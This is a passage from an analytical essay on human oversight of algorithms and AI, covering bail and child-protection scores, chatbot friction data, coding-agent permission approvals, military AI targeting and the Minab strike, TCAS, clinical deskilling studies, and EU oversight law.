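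The evidence warrants caution for three reasons. Removals are an imperfect test because a county is more likely to discover danger in a home it investigates, although the score cannot influence investigators directly because they do not see it. *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017) recounts that Vaithianathan also led the team that won the contract to build the tool. Finally, comparing screeners with and without the tool does not show whether the county would have done better or worse if supervisors had accepted every default.

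In a trial in Larimer County, Colorado, researchers randomly gave child-protection workers access to a similar score and counted how many children were admitted to hospital with injuries. Missing outcomes are much less of a problem here than in the bail studies, because a child can be admitted whether or not the county investigates. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access to the score reduced these admissions. They add that the results suggest the score freed workers to concentrate on other important parts of the allegations. If so, the workers benefited partly by spending less effort on what the score already covered.

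Disagreeing with the Allegheny tool took more work than agreeing. In interviews described in the county's review, some screeners said they were reluctant to do that extra work or felt pressure to follow the score. They did not know which data the tool used, and some reran it with slightly different information to find out. The county also did not tell them what happened to families after their recommendations, so they had little chance to learn when their own judgment was better than the score.

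### Spanish police and VioGén

Spain's police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection she receives. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low. In a 2022 external audit, the research foundation Eticas reported that officers kept the software's level in about 95% of cases.

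That is far less friction than in the American courts, but it is hard to tell whether this is a good sign. Officers may agree because the levels are usually right. They may also lack the time or confidence to question them, or fear having to justify a change.

The results of the overrides are also hard to interpret. If an officer raises the level and no attack follows, the extra protection may have prevented one, or the woman may never have been in danger. The mistake is obvious when an officer leaves a low level unchanged and the man attacks her. Police records can therefore show some of the overrides that officers should have made, but they are much less useful for judging the ones officers did make. As with the acne prescriptions in Utah, having officers record their own answer before seeing the system's, at least in a sample of cases, would show how often they disagree privately and then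 give way.

### A quarter of a million chats

A judge or police officer can accept or reject an algorithm's score, while someone using a chatbot can also correct it, question its reasoning or ask it to try again. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do in 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. It defined friction broadly as anything that impeded or slowed the user's progress, including vague requests and misunderstandings as well as wrong answers, and found it in 49.7% of the conversations.

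The user and Claude both contributed in 42.0% of those cases, typically because the user left something out and Claude guessed wrong about what they wanted. Claude alone was the source in 38.6%, mostly because it could not do what the user asked and less often because it made something up. The user alone was the source in 19.4%, nearly always because the request was vague.

Better models should reduce friction caused by missing abilities. Friction from vague requests may last longer, because people often don't know exactly what they want until they see a version they dislike, and no model can infer a preference that the user has not yet formed.

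In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users actively tried to fix the problem. In about half, they corrected the misunderstanding or supplied what was missing, and in 22.3% they reworded or repeated their request. Others gave up, changed the subject or told Claude to fix it.

Friction counted as productive if it led to clarification, learning or a better result. It was productive in 81.5% of the conversations in which users challenged Claude's reasoning and 76.8% of those in which they corrected a factual error, compared with 61.8% for all kinds of repair together. Rewording a request was less successful, perhaps because it gave Claude little information about what had gone wrong.

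People usually challenge the AI's reasoning when they have noticed a flaw in it, and those who notice flaws probably know more about the subject. Users who object without having noticed a flaw could succeed much less often, so these figures do not show that everyone should challenge the AI more.

Users were generally more active when more depended on the result. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial, private tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, such as contracts and regulatory filings. Users mainly accepted Claude's output as is in 21% of the trivial conversations and 13% of the high-stakes ones.

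But the trend partly reversed at the highest level. Users mainly adapted the output to their own needs in 60% of conversations about consequential tasks, the second-highest level, but in 52% at the highest. Criticism was also less common at the highest level than for everyday work tasks. Instead, the share of users who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%.

Shao and colleagues offer two interpretations of this. People may be examining the output most closely before they rely on it, or human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. Each could be true of different users. A tenant who asks what a lease clause means may check the answer carefully but may not know enough to recognize that it is wrong.

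The method has several weaknesses. An AI labelled the conversations, following instructions the researchers had tested on ten public conversations for each feature. In those tests, the AI's labels at first matched the researchers' own only 56% of the time, so the researchers revised the instructions until every label matched. Perfect agreement on the examples used for the revisions is weak evidence of accuracy on a quarter of a million others. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran the analysis and supplied only grouped results, so the researchers could not read the conversations to check the labels.

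A "productive" conversation can also end with a wrong answer. If a user wrongly challenges a sound answer and Claude gives in, the conversation may look like a successful correction. Half of the conversations had no friction, some because Claude was right and others because the user did not notice that it was wrong. The data cannot separate these cases, so a fall in friction from one year to the next would not by itself show improvement.

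### Approving an agent's actions

The chat study left out AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps and can act on a computer directly. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks the user for permission before it changes a file or runs a command. One task can produce dozens of these requests. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of them.

A 93% approval rate does not show whether users read the requests. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests would do damage. A user who refused 70 at random would probably stop at most one of the harmful requests, but would have the same approval rate as a user whose 70 refusals included all ten.

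Most requests are probably harmless, so even a careful user should approve most of them. But approving can become a habit, much as clinicians learn to dismiss drug alerts when few of them matter. A request that a user approves without reading takes time, provides no protection and creates a false record that a person checked it, so removing it would lose nothing of value.

Anthropic responded by offering a mode in which a second AI model screens the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. This removes most of the interruptions, but it also moves the checking from the user to a program, whose mistakes the user may never see.

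### What practice changes

Friction between officials and algorithms has often persisted after years of use, which suggests that unfamiliarity is not its main cause. The mid-Atlantic city introduced its bail algorithm in the mid-2000s, and its judges were still overriding 18% of recommendations between 2016 and 2020. In Virginia, judges appeared to use the risk score less as the years passed, which suggests that they did not find it helpful. Experience can also make people differ from one another. In Allegheny County, senior screeners persistently sent more reports for investigation, as Cheng and Chouldechova found in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022).

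Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users let Claude Code, a coding agent, act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people who had used it about ten times.

Part of this increase occurs because people who approve each step can refuse the next one, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also differ from beginners in other ways, since people who disliked the agent would have stopped using it. Still, the two changes together look more like a new way of supervising than a loss of interest. Users stop answering routine questions and step in when something seems wrong.

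The fifth premise is therefore right about some workflow friction. Designers can remove many approval requests, and users seem glad when they do. There is much less evidence that disagreement disappears with practice. In the courts it persisted for years, often because of different aims or information. Users of coding agents appear to express it at a different point in the work.

However, a refusal prevents an action, while an interruption usually comes after the agent has begun. Interrupting may be good enough if the agent has changed a file the user can restore, but not if it has already sent an email.

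## Speed: when decisions outrun checking

The sixth premise of the argument for seamless teaming is that the speed gained is worth having. This is most convincing where an opponent or a hazard moves faster than a person can think, but some hurried decisions have no real deadline. Where speed is needed, people can often think the decision through and agree on a rule in advance, though the rule can be wrong or out of date.

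### The argument from machine speed

An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, begins its case for speed with cyber defence. When someone discloses a security flaw in a program, attackers race to exploit it before defenders install a fix. The essay cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between disclosure and the first observed attack. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. Its projections have the average falling below a minute by 2028.

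AI tools are starting to write fixes for the flaws they find and send them to a person for approval. AI can speed up every step before the approval, but the defence is still limited by how fast a person can decide. An attacker who lets an AI act alone has no such limit. According to the essay, a human review that seemed prudent in 2020 is now "the step that ensures we lose" in some situations.

The essay accepts that people add value in planning and intelligence analysis, that reviewers still catch some of the AI's errors, and that lethal force is a harder case, and it does not recommend removing people everywhere. It also argues that a reviewer who redoes the AI's work loses much of the time the AI saved, while one who doesn't may contribute nothing. This dilemma is too stark, because checking an answer can be much quicker than finding it, as it was for people tracing a highlighted route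 through a maze. But the essay rightly raises the question of what a reviewer can achieve in the time available.

In this invented example, whether a review is worth the delay depends on the attacker's speed. Suppose that one in 20 of an AI's fixes is faulty and would cause an outage costing $200,000. A reviewer takes an hour and catches half of the faulty fixes, so the review saves an average of $5,000 per fix (0.05 × 0.5 × $200,000). During that hour, an attacker may break in, which would cost $500,000. In the table, an attack is assumed to be equally likely at any moment.

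| Average time until an attack | Chance of an attack during the review | Average cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.14% | $700 |
| 1 day | 4.1% | $20,400 |
| 1 hour | 63% | $316,000 |

The review is worthwhile if attacks take a month on average but not if they take a day, even though the reviewer is equally skilled in both cases.

Most organisations have more time to fix a flaw than the Zero Day Clock might suggest, because it tracks the first attack on anyone, and they are not the first victim. A faulty fix at a power station might also do more damage than a break-in. Defenders can sometimes disconnect the vulnerable program while someone reviews the fix, so they lose some service during the delay but are not left exposed.

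### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force ran experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) to test how much time AI could save in planning attacks. In the second, held in July, software had to choose the best available weapon for each target. It made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working without it, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. After two weeks of development, the software was about as accurate as people.

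The third experiment, in September, involved more complicated plans, such as a bomber's route with the refuelling and other support it would need. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

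The difference in speed is so large that the details of the measurement hardly matter. The difference in quality is harder to interpret, because the Air Force's announcement compares the best of several machines with typical human performance. It does not give an average for the machines or a figure for the best human crew.

Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force, who worked on the experiments, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that not all of the software's plans in the second experiment were viable. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human team produced three in 16 minutes. (Ten to three is far less than 30 to one, so the figures in the two accounts probably measure different things.) Claude's example of a flawed plan was one that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud,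 which can block its view of the target. He expected to need a person in the process for the foreseeable future.

The organisers of the third experiment saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant AI output. But their simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added some of its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the software had stopped making the kind of mistake Claude described.

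### Choosing among hundreds of plans

The published figures mostly describe the plans that machines and people produced. The second experiment compared crews with and without the software, but the announcement omits which plans the crews chose and how well they chose under pressure. Those omissions matter because a crew that receives more good plans does not necessarily pick a better one.

More than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to look at the 300 for one problem, three times as long as the human team took to plan by hand. In practice, the software would have to shorten the list, and how it ranked the plans would largely determine the decision.

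A list of options does make doubt less costly. When there are only two options, someone who wrongly rejects good advice ends up with the bad option. With a list, they can move on to the next plan and lose only some time. Suppose that 97% of the plans are viable, and an officer accepts 95% of viable plans and 50% of the others. With only two options, this officer's doubt would lower the success rate from 97% to about 94%. With a list, the first plan the officer accepts will be viable

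(0.97 × 0.95) ÷ (0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.5)

or 98.4% of the time. The officer's doubt almost halves the failure rate, even though the software is very accurate.

This works only if the next plan is likely to be sound when the first one isn't. If the software ignores cloud cover, every plan that relies on an infrared weapon may fail for the same reason. The officer has to think of the weather, which is harder in a hurry. A 30-second limit also made people less accurate in Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment.

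The speed figures also leave out the time people spend improving a plan. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third experiment, was sceptical of the software at first but came to trust it more. She told Henley that some of its plans were "about 80% solutions" and useful as a starting point. If an officer spends five minutes on the other 20%, the team takes minutes rather than seconds, though it is still much faster than people alone.

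### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Counts of the dead vary, but Iranian authorities put the number at more than 150, most of them children. US military investigators preliminarily concluded that American forces were probably responsible.

The school was once inside the perimeter of a naval compound belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The school also had its own website.

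An analyst had noticed the change, but the note stayed in a separate intelligence tool and never reached the official database that planners used for the strike list, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which draws on CNN's reporting. The Pentagon's targeting systems warned that some records on Iran were out of date. CNN's anonymous sources said senior commanders bypassed these warnings. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war, Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this account.

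In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports the mission's finding that US forces had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site but did not verify it sufficiently. The mission judged their conduct reckless, which is worse than negligent. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission also concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. A US officer had submitted an initial report on the Pentagon's own investigation in April, but the administration had not released the investigation's findings by mid-September.

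The two accounts of the intelligence imply different degrees of urgency. A report that a commander was at the site would have been a reason to act quickly, because the commander could leave. A naval base doesn't move, so if planners chose the building because an old record listed it as part of the base, they could have checked it weeks before the war.

Planners may have good military reason to hit many targets at once, before the enemy can hide or fire back, but that doesn't explain why they would leave the checking until the last moment. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which is on average at least one every 86 seconds. If checking a fixed target took an hour, 25 analysts could check 1,000 in a 40-hour week before the strikes began.

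Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that officials cut the team for preventing civilian harm at the Pentagon's Central Command from ten people to one, though they later refilled some of the posts.

### What is known about Maven's role

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. It uses Anthropic's Claude to help rank targets. Military Times reports that the system generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the war.

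Nobody has publicly established whether Maven proposed the school as a target, ranked it highly or supplied its coordinates. More than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school and whether a person had verified the target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Central Command declined to comment on AI's role while the investigation continued. US investigators examined whether AI was to blame. The New York Times (2026) adds that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

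There are reasons to doubt that the mistake began with AI. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the site had probably been on US target lists for years, and warned against assuming that Maven had nominated it (Gupta, 2026, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*). Other former officials blamed outdated data that people had entered into Maven. Similar mistakes happened long before such systems existed. In 1999, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners misidentified the building, and databases that might have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address.

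AI could have contributed without making the original error. Software that can turn old records into a strike list within hours gives people less time to notice that a record is wrong, and a longer list gives them less time to check each target. This may have happened at Minab, but the public evidence doesn't show that it did.

### Two aircraft over Überlingen

Pilots have long faced decisions that leave no time for discussion. Most airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS. When two equipped aircraft are on course to collide, their systems coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots usually carry out the manoeuvre, so TCAS is an automated adviser.

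On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich, who was working alone at two screens, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the planes' automatic collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

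The Boeing's crew followed its TCAS instruction to descend. On the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the controller repeated the instruction to descend, and the crew continued down. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev crew had reasons for its choice. Controllers normally decide which aircraft should climb or descend, and they can see traffic that a crew cannot. German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew had to decide whether to follow the controller or TCAS while the aircraft converged. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japanese airliners the year before, when one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb.

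In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even when it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is responding to TCAS, the controller must stop directing the aircraft's path until the conflict with the other aircraft is over.

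The rule's main benefit is coordination. A crew that climbs on a TCAS instruction is safe only if the other crew doesn't climb too. Each crew needs to know what the other will do, and neither has time to ask. A pilot who disobeys the instruction, even with a sensible reason to doubt it, can cause a collision because the other crew can't know about that doubt.

A rule fixed in advance still depends on people following it correctly. Pilots sometimes respond to TCAS too slowly or too gently, and some manoeuvre the wrong way. Airbus therefore developed an autopilot function that flies the manoeuvre, which removes the pilot's delay but still lets the pilot take over.

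### Deliberating earlier

The TCAS rule moved deliberation from the cockpit to the design stage. Engineers and regulators had years to debate the instructions and test them on simulated encounters, so that a crew would not have to work them out in half a minute. When an officer approves each AI recommendation as soon as it arrives, the decision can be just as fast even though no one has ever thought about that kind of case.

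In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled military decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If people have only seconds to approve a decision, deliberating beforehand may give them more control than the approval does. Automated air defences already work this way. They can engage a target without further human intervention, but only in a narrow range of situations and within limits people have set in advance (Summers, 2026, *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*).

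Cyber defenders could use the same approach. A hospital might let an AI install fixes immediately on office computers, where staff can undo a bad one, but require a person to approve any change to the machines that keep patients alive. Staff would set these rules once, with time to consult the people who use the machines. The AI could then respond within seconds on most computers.

Some judgments are difficult to make in advance. Summers writes that in British military practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could be lawful, while a policy adviser considers whether it should happen. A lawful strike may still anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs, and whether it will depends on the politics at the time. Summers accepts that Western armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight while using AI at full speed. He wants governments to agree now on which judgments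 humans must keep making, and to use AI to improve oversight as well as speed up targeting.

AI could also ease the conflict between speed and care by doing some of the checking. Software that ranks a thousand targets could compare each record with recent satellite images and search for the website of a school at the same address. It would miss some mistakes and raise false alarms, but people could spend their time on the records it flagged.

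### When the rule itself is wrong

The Überlingen collision also exposed a weakness in TCAS. The Boeing's crew obeyed their instruction to descend, but descending was safe only if the Tupolev climbed. Once both aircraft were descending, TCAS could have helped by telling the Boeing to climb. The version in use could reverse its instructions in some situations, but it did not do so here. Engineers later improved the software to better detect when the other aircraft was not following its instruction, and European regulators made the new version compulsory.

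Aviation mostly handles faulty rules by allowing pilots narrow exceptions in flight and correcting the rules afterwards. A pilot who sees the other aircraft clearly may sometimes be right to break a rule, but if pilots did this often, no crew could rely on what the other would do, and the original problem would return. Correcting a rule afterwards doesn't help the people on the flight that reveals the fault, but it works fairly well because aircraft and radar record what happened, investigators publish what they find, and every airline uses much the same system.

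The target record for Minab was also a decision people had made in advance. Whoever first listed the compound as a military site may have been right. The record became wrong when the school separated from the compound, and nobody corrected it for about a decade, so following it quickly and precisely made the mistake more certain.

The armed forces could give such records an expiry date, so that a site drops off the target list until someone checks it again. This would add friction, but it would barely slow decisions in battle if analysts did the checks beforehand. Urgent threats, such as a missile launcher about to fire, might need an exception. The exception would have to be narrow because, if CNN's sources are right, commanders in the Minab case decided they were in too much of a hurry to heed the warnings about old records.

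Correcting a rule also depends on learning from its failures. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows such a strike, according to Cohen. A US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. But CNN's sources said Central Command had restricted information from the investigation's interviews to a handful of officers, although it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid the same mistake.

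## Skill and responsibility: what a person needs in order to object

The seventh premise of the argument for seamless teaming is that the person stays in charge throughout. To be in charge, a person needs the skill to notice when the AI is wrong, the authority and time to do something about it, and a share of the blame that matches their control. A team can lose any of these even if a person still signs every decision.

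Suppose a clerk in a benefits office handles 240 claims in an eight-hour day. Software recommends paying or refusing each one, and she may overrule it. In the past year she has approved every recommendation. Her record would be the same if the software had always been right, if she had lost the ability to tell when it was wrong, or if she had never had time to look.

### Ironies of automation

People who only watch a machine can lose the skill they need to correct it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this happens in industrial plants and cockpits. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave those operators the tasks they couldn't automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

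An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After monitoring for a long time, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. But taking over demands more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. Knowledge also fades, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have that experience.

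Monitoring is hard even for someone who still has the skill. After about half an hour, people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Some managers make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also called the job "an impossible task", because operators must judge whether a computer's decisions are right when the computer was installed to make better decisions than they can.

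Bainbridge's argument is too strong for some kinds of advice. People can recognise a wrong answer even when they could not have found a better one, as they did when a highlighted route went through the wall of a maze. The clerk may also know something the software doesn't, such as what a claimant wrote in a letter. The argument applies best when the person and the machine work from the same information and the machine uses it better.

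She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Among other things, she suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Airlines similarly encourage pilots to fly by hand on occasion to maintain their skills, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. A benefits office has no such custom. A clerk who decided claims herself for ten years before the software arrived may still recognize a wrongful refusal, but her successor may never have learned how.

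### Colonoscopies after the AI is switched off

Doctors have begun to test whether AI has this effect on them. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI before the software was introduced with those done without AI afterwards.

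The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) was still linked with AI after adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less focused and less motivated without it.

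Other things also changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Detection also fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

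The results with the AI switched on are another reason for caution. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered both rates, or the AI might have made up for only part of a real loss of attention. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after.

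A larger Norwegian study found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
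|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their polyp detection rate afterwards suggests that part of the gain lasted, but their last group of patients was older, and after adjustment the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start. The experienced doctors' rate changed little, but a modest loss remains possible, since the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two.

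The two studies also addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital that planned to stop using AI, but a hospital that uses it every day needs to know how its doctors perform when the AI misses something or breaks down. The Polish study comes closer to that situation.

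### Evidence that people learn from AI

People can also learn from AI. The clinicians in Kenya seem to have learned from AI Consult's warnings within a few weeks. A much longer Japanese study of colonoscopy covered 53 doctors and 4,712 procedures over three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who found adenomas in at least 25% of patients at the start kept improving in the procedures they did without AI. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

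*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, calls this reassuring but points out that the study took place at a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. Some of the doctors would probably have improved over three years anyway. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, raises the more worrying possibility that the AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. Doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the procedures without AI, and they also found more large adenomas. The study did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed, but a doctor could in principle improve on the usual measure of skill while getting worse at finding the most serious growths.

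The evidence therefore doesn't show that using AI generally destroys skill, but there is least evidence about people who never learned to work without AI. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could become a crutch for trainees, hiding their lack of skill until someone takes it away. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) similarly argue that military commanders learn to judge uncertain situations through repeated practice, so officers who defer to AI from the start may never acquire that judgment. Their proposed remedies include having commanders record the reasoning behind their decisions and keeping staff able to work without AI.

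People learn from AI when it corrects a view they have already formed. The clerk forms no view, so the software has nothing to correct. Her office could have her decide a dozen claims a day before she sees the recommendation, and let her change her answer afterwards so that claimants would lose nothing. This would keep her skill in use, and her disagreements with the software would show whether she still had it.

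### When a score is the decision

Even if the clerk can still spot a wrongful refusal, she needs time to find one. With 240 claims a day, she has two minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, she can check 24 claims and must approve the software's decisions on the other 216 more or less unread. If the software gets 12 of the 240 wrong, a random check of 24 will find about one of them, even though she formally has full authority over all 12.

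European data protection law has long distinguished between decisions that a machine makes and decisions that a person makes with a machine's help. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing". Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation can escape the restriction by adding a person who approves everything.

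The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and she wanted to know how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have been left without an explanation, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain the score.

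By the same reasoning, the software's recommendation on a benefits claim might be the real decision, whoever signs it. This is uncertain because the SCHUFA case involved two separate organisations and the court did not say exactly how heavily a decision-maker must rely on the score. The ruling brings such scores under the GDPR's restriction rather than banning them, and the restriction has exceptions, for example where a national law authorises the decision and protects the person concerned.

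An organisation could respond by making its staff disagree more often. Green cites official guidance that encourages this by warning that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But a clerk could pass such a test by overruling the algorithm at random.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires more than a human signature on decisions made with high-risk systems, which include software that helps decide who receives public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the duty to design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support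 them.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much. In Skitka's experiments, teaching people about it prevented only some of their errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on the companies that provide AI, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The clerk, for example, could know all about automation bias and still have only two minutes per claim.

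The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. Two people are less likely than one to approve a match out of habit, although both start from the system's suggestion and may make the same mistake. However, if national or EU lawmakers consider the two-person rule disproportionate, they can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of its worst harm.

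These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as those for benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

International commitments are much vaguer. After the presidents of the United States and China met in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks recorded this agreement. A written version would still need to define "involved", because the word could cover an officer who approves every target within two seconds.

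### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies ask. They often follow wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm, they tend to make the result worse. Second, officials who wrongly believe a person will catch the errors may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected, so the rule can leave the public less protected than no rule at all.

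Green's clearest example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court worried that COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, might be inaccurate and biased, but it let judges consider the score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It then upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score that changes no sentences can't improve sentencing and so has no purpose.

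One reply to Green is that some people override algorithms well, as the Allegheny County screeners and a minority of bail judges did. Another is that some overrides that look harmful reflect a different aim, as in Virginia's courts. Green mentions the Allegheny County evidence and accepts that better design, such as asking people for their own answer before showing them the algorithm's, may improve oversight.

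These replies show that human oversight sometimes works, which is less than the policies assume. They don't refute Green's main demand, that an agency show by experiment that its own staff can oversee a particular algorithm before relying on them to do so. The benefits office would have to test its clerks on claims with known answers, giving them two minutes for each.

### The moral crumple zone

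If the software wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant loses her home, an inquiry will find the clerk's name on the refusal. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame falls on the person nearest to an accident, even if they had little control over it. Elish compares the human operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology.

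One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, which the autopilot needs, so it handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled: its wings no longer produced enough lift. Lowering the nose in time would have ended the stall. Work in Progress' *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (2017) describes the original problem as relatively benign.

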